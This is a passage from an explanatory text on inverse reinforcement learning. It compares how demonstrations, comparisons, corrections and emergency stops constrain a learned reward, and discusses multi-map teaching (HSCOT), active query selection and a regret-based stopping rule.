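Watching the person on the new map is safer. With the gate open, the value gap between Round and Direct at S is 6, which is the difference between their rewards. On the old map the gap was 3 because Round led to B, so the value of B must be −3. This fixes the rewards of all three actions at B. The rewards are then known except for a constant added to both actions at S, which is counted exactly once in every trip.

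Cao and colleagues prove the general version for soft Q-values. If the learner knows β and observes the demonstrator acting on the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two suitable discount factors, it can recover the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are sufficiently different when adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as shaping in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for two environments to suffice, and notes that observing expert policies can never determine the constant.

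One environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust cite a condition from *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021), which requires the graph of possible moves to be coverable and aperiodic. Coverable means roughly that the person can reach every state, and aperiodic means that the lengths of the possible round trips have no common factor above 1. For example, moves on a chessboard are not aperiodic if the person must move one square up, down or sideways each turn. They always alternate between black and white squares, so a bonus for black squares never affects their choices, but it does if they may also stand still.

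### Four kinds of feedback as constraints

In July 2026, Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with three other kinds of feedback in the limit of infinite β, where each kind gives linear constraints on w.

| Feedback | Preferred trajectory | Rejected trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The one the person showed | Every other trajectory from the same start |
| Comparison | The one the person chose | The other one, which may start elsewhere |
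| Correction | The person's improved version | The robot's own attempt from the same start |
| Emergency stop | The attempt up to the stop, then staying put | The whole attempt |

Their three propositions state that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible set than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. It is easy to show that comparisons can't leave a larger set, because every constraint from the other types of feedback is also the answer to some comparison. Showing that the set is strictly smaller requires a comparison whose answer the other feedback doesn't already imply.

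Demonstrations leave such gaps because they show that the best trajectory is at least as good as each alternative, but not how the alternatives rank against each other. Under the true weights, Round-Loop returns −6 and Direct returns −7. The weights (−1,−3) satisfy every constraint from the demonstration, yet they rank Direct above Round-Loop. Asking the person to compare these two routes adds the constraint 4w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0. This raises the smallest possible mud penalty from the equivalent of two steps to four, and narrows the wedge of consistent weights from 26.6 to 14.0 degrees. Without that comparison, if someone closed Continue, a learner with the weights (−1,−3) would take Direct and get a true return 1 lower than Round-Loop's.

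The person prefers every dry route to every muddy one, so no other comparison on this map narrows the wedge further. A perfectly rational person's comparisons show how they rank the routes, but not how much they prefer one to another. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind leave a wedge here, whereas unlimited noisy demonstrations with a known β leave a single point.

Some pairs of suboptimal trajectories add nothing to what the demonstration implies. For example, the person also prefers Direct to Round-Cut, which has one more step, but the demonstration already implies that steps are undesirable. Larian and colleagues therefore assume that for each of the other kinds of feedback there is at least one new ordering, meaning that the rewards that satisfy all feedback of that kind but violate the ordering have positive volume. They call this assumption genericity.

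The assumption fails for corrections in the walk. Comparing routes from S with each other, and routes from B with each other, already gives the 14.0-degree wedge, and comparing a route from S with one from B doesn't narrow it further. The assumption can also fail for demonstrations when there are ties. If the true mud penalty were exactly two steps, the person might demonstrate both Direct and Round-Continue, and the two demonstrations together would fix the penalty at two. Comparisons would leave every penalty from one step to three possible, because the definition of the comparison region uses only strict preferences.

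Emergency stops are the most limited kind of feedback. The preferred and rejected trajectories are the same up to the stop, so their feature counts can differ only in features that appear on the interrupted trajectory. Stopping a robot on a dry route therefore can't reveal anything about mud, whereas comparing that route with a muddy one can.

The printed formulas for corrections and emergency stops need a small fix. They impose the constraint on every eligible pair of trajectories, regardless of which is better under the true reward. The propositions make sense only if the constraint is limited to pairs in which the true reward favours the preferred trajectory.

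### What a limited number of queries buys

Results that assume unlimited feedback are a poor guide for a practitioner who can ask only ten questions. Larian and colleagues therefore measured the size of the feasible set on one small gridworld with two features. They used between 1 and 20 random queries of each kind and repeated each setting 100 times. They estimated the set's size as the share of points in the unit disk that satisfied every constraint.

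Demonstrations left the smallest set at every budget. A single demonstration left a narrow wedge, which changed little afterwards. Comparisons started with a wide wedge that shrank steadily and was almost as narrow as the one from demonstrations after 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off at much larger sets because repeated queries tended to cut in similar directions.

The paper says comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but in its measured volumes they only catch up. The experiment also counts a demonstration and a comparison as one query each, although a demonstration provides constraints at every state it visits and usually takes the person longer. The comparisons were also chosen at random. On the walk, a second demonstration from a perfect optimiser adds nothing, while comparing Round-Loop with Direct rules out almost half of the remaining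 reward functions.

### When one map is not enough

Some ambiguity remains with every kind of feedback. Suppose each route on the walk also crosses the same road once, just before the goal. If the learner adds road crossings as a third feature, every complete route has a count of 1, so the difference between any two routes is 0. No demonstration, comparison or correction between complete routes would then show whether the person loves crossing roads or dreads it.

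Larian and colleagues prove this in general. If a feature difference between trajectories on the second map can't be made by adding and scaling the differences possible on the first, part of it is perpendicular to every difference on the first map. Adding a multiple of this perpendicular part to the true weights changes no comparison on the first map, but a large enough multiple reverses one on the second. The same argument applies to a noisy demonstrator (finite β) when transitions are deterministic, because the softmax depends only on differences in return.

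The theorem covers only directions that a map never tests. The walk tests both of its original features, but a perfect optimiser's feedback still sets no upper limit on the mud penalty. On a second map where the dry detour took six extra steps, a person with the true weights would go through the mud, which would show that the penalty is at most six steps.

How much demonstrations narrow the feasible set depends heavily on the layout. The researchers drew 200 random layouts of a 2 × 3 grid with white and grey cells, and computed the feasible set from all the optimal demonstrations in each. The set was a thin wedge for some layouts and much larger for others, typically those with more grey cells, where the alternatives differ less in their features.

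### Choosing the maps and the questions together

Their teaching algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT to several maps and several kinds of feedback. The teacher knows the true reward and the layout of every training map, and proceeds in two stages:

1. List every distinct constraint that some piece of feedback on some training map could provide. Repeatedly choose the map that offers the most constraints not yet covered, until the chosen maps cover the whole list.
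2. Within the chosen maps, repeatedly choose the piece of feedback that provides the most constraints not yet covered, until none are left.

The first stage keeps the number of maps low, which makes sense when setting up a new environment takes more effort than asking another question. The list excludes duplicates, but its definition allows constraints that others imply. Brown and Niekum's results suggest that removing the implied constraints could save many queries.

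Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two simulated domains with deterministic transitions. One was a 6 × 6 gridworld. In the other, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, and the reward depended on four features, which were distance to the goal, being on lava, being next to lava, and a small penalty per step. Each domain had 50 layouts that shared a reward, and the teacher never saw 10 of them. The baseline chose the same number of queries at random across the training layouts. A maximum-margin learner then inferred a reward from each set of queries, and the researchers measured its regret on the 10 unseen layouts, meaning the return it lost compared with the best policy. They repeated the process with 10 random seeds.

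HSCOT had zero regret on the unseen gridworlds with every kind of feedback, and close to zero in the lava domain. Random teaching did worse in every case. HSCOT also covered every constraint on the list, while random teaching covered a small fraction. This result is less informative because HSCOT doesn't stop until it has covered them all.

The next table gives the average number of maps each method used.

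| Feedback | Gridworld, HSCOT | Gridworld, random | Lava, HSCOT | Lava, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The differences are modest, partly because the budgets were small. If the baseline was equally likely to pick any of the 40 training maps, it would need only about six queries to use 5.2 of them. So HSCOT's advantage seems to come mostly from which maps it used and what it asked about them. With demonstrations, about five well-chosen maps were enough to learn a reward that worked on layouts without demonstrations.

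Emergency stops did better with random queries than the theory suggests. In the lava domain, they beat random comparisons because people stop a robot when it is about to enter lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch. Emergency stops were less reliable with HSCOT, leaving an average regret of 0.188 in one set of 50 lava layouts where the other three kinds of feedback left none.

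These results come from small deterministic problems and a simulated teacher who never makes a mistake. As we saw earlier, hard constraints fail quickly with a demonstrator at β = 1, and the paper leaves noisy human feedback to future work. Like SCOT, HSCOT can't help a teacher who can't state the reward.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested a learner that doesn't know the reward and chooses its own questions. They used eight 25 × 25 gridworlds, four for learning and four for testing, with a reward based on the red, green and blue values of each cell. In each of ten rounds, the learner could ask for a demonstration between a given start and goal, or for a comparison between two trajectories. It treated the answers as hard constraints and chose the query it expected to leave the smallest feasible set. The researchers averaged the results over 50 true rewards.

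Demonstrations were the better choice early on, when the learner knew little, but their benefit soon levelled off. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed the set further. A learner that could use both ended with lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer rounds than one that used only comparisons.

This differs from the budget sweep, where comparisons were still behind after 20 queries. The difference is probably because Jeon and colleagues' learner chose its comparisons, while Larian and colleagues drew theirs at random. The selection rule may have favoured demonstrations slightly, since it used the average result for a demonstration and the worst result for a comparison, but comparisons still won later.

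A robot-arm example in the same paper shows how few extra questions may be needed. The designer first wrote a rough reward that worked in two training scenes but left many candidate rewards. One improved trajectory and one comparison then ruled out enough of them that every remaining reward produced the right motion in all four scenes, including two not used in training.

If the person chooses which kind of feedback to give, that choice is evidence too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path may think that every correction leads through lava. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a learner that treated the choice as evidence had lower regret than one that ignored it when people chose the kind of feedback sensibly, but higher regret when they chose at random. This problem doesn't arise when the learner decides which kind of feedback to ask for.

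### A rule for when to stop

Before asking for anything more, the learner should check whether its remaining uncertainty affects what it will do. Kleine Buening and colleagues provide a test. For each map where it might act, the learner finds the policy with the lowest average regret over its posterior, then picks the map where that policy's average regret is highest. They prove that if this regret is zero, the posterior mean reward gives an optimal policy on every map in the set. In practice, the learner can stop once the regret is too small to justify another question.

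When the expected regret on some map is too high, that map is a good place for the next demonstration. Suppose the demonstrated walk has left every mud penalty from 2 to 10 equally likely, with the step weight at −1, and the learner may face maps where avoiding one mud cell takes any number of extra steps. On the original map the detour takes two extra steps, and the expected regret is zero. The expected regret is highest, at 1, on a map where the detour takes six. A perfectly rational person with the true weights goes through the mud on that map, so the penalty is at most 6. The next map should have a four-step detour, because the expected regret is now highest there. The person takes the detour, so the penalty must lie between 4 and 6, and the highest expected regret falls to 0.25.

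A comparison can sometimes replace a new map: the learner can simply ask whether the person would rather walk six extra steps or cross the mud. A perfectly rational answer to a well-chosen comparison removes about half of the feasible set of rewards. If a demonstration and a comparison take the person equally long, the learner should ask for another demonstration only when it is expected to remove more than half. If a demonstration takes three times as long, it has to remove more than seven-eighths, which is what three good comparisons would remove. When no available pair of trajectories separates the remaining rewards, the learner needs a new map for either kind of query.

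Noise makes the switch less abrupt, since each further trip gives a little more information about the size of the gaps. At β = 1, with the step weight fixed, the learner needs about 17 trips from S to estimate the mud penalty with a standard error of 1. If the person answers comparisons with the same β, about five answers comparing Round-Loop with Direct give the same precision, because those two routes are nearly equally good. Comparing Round-Continue with Round-Cut instead would take about 57 answers, more than three times the number of trips.
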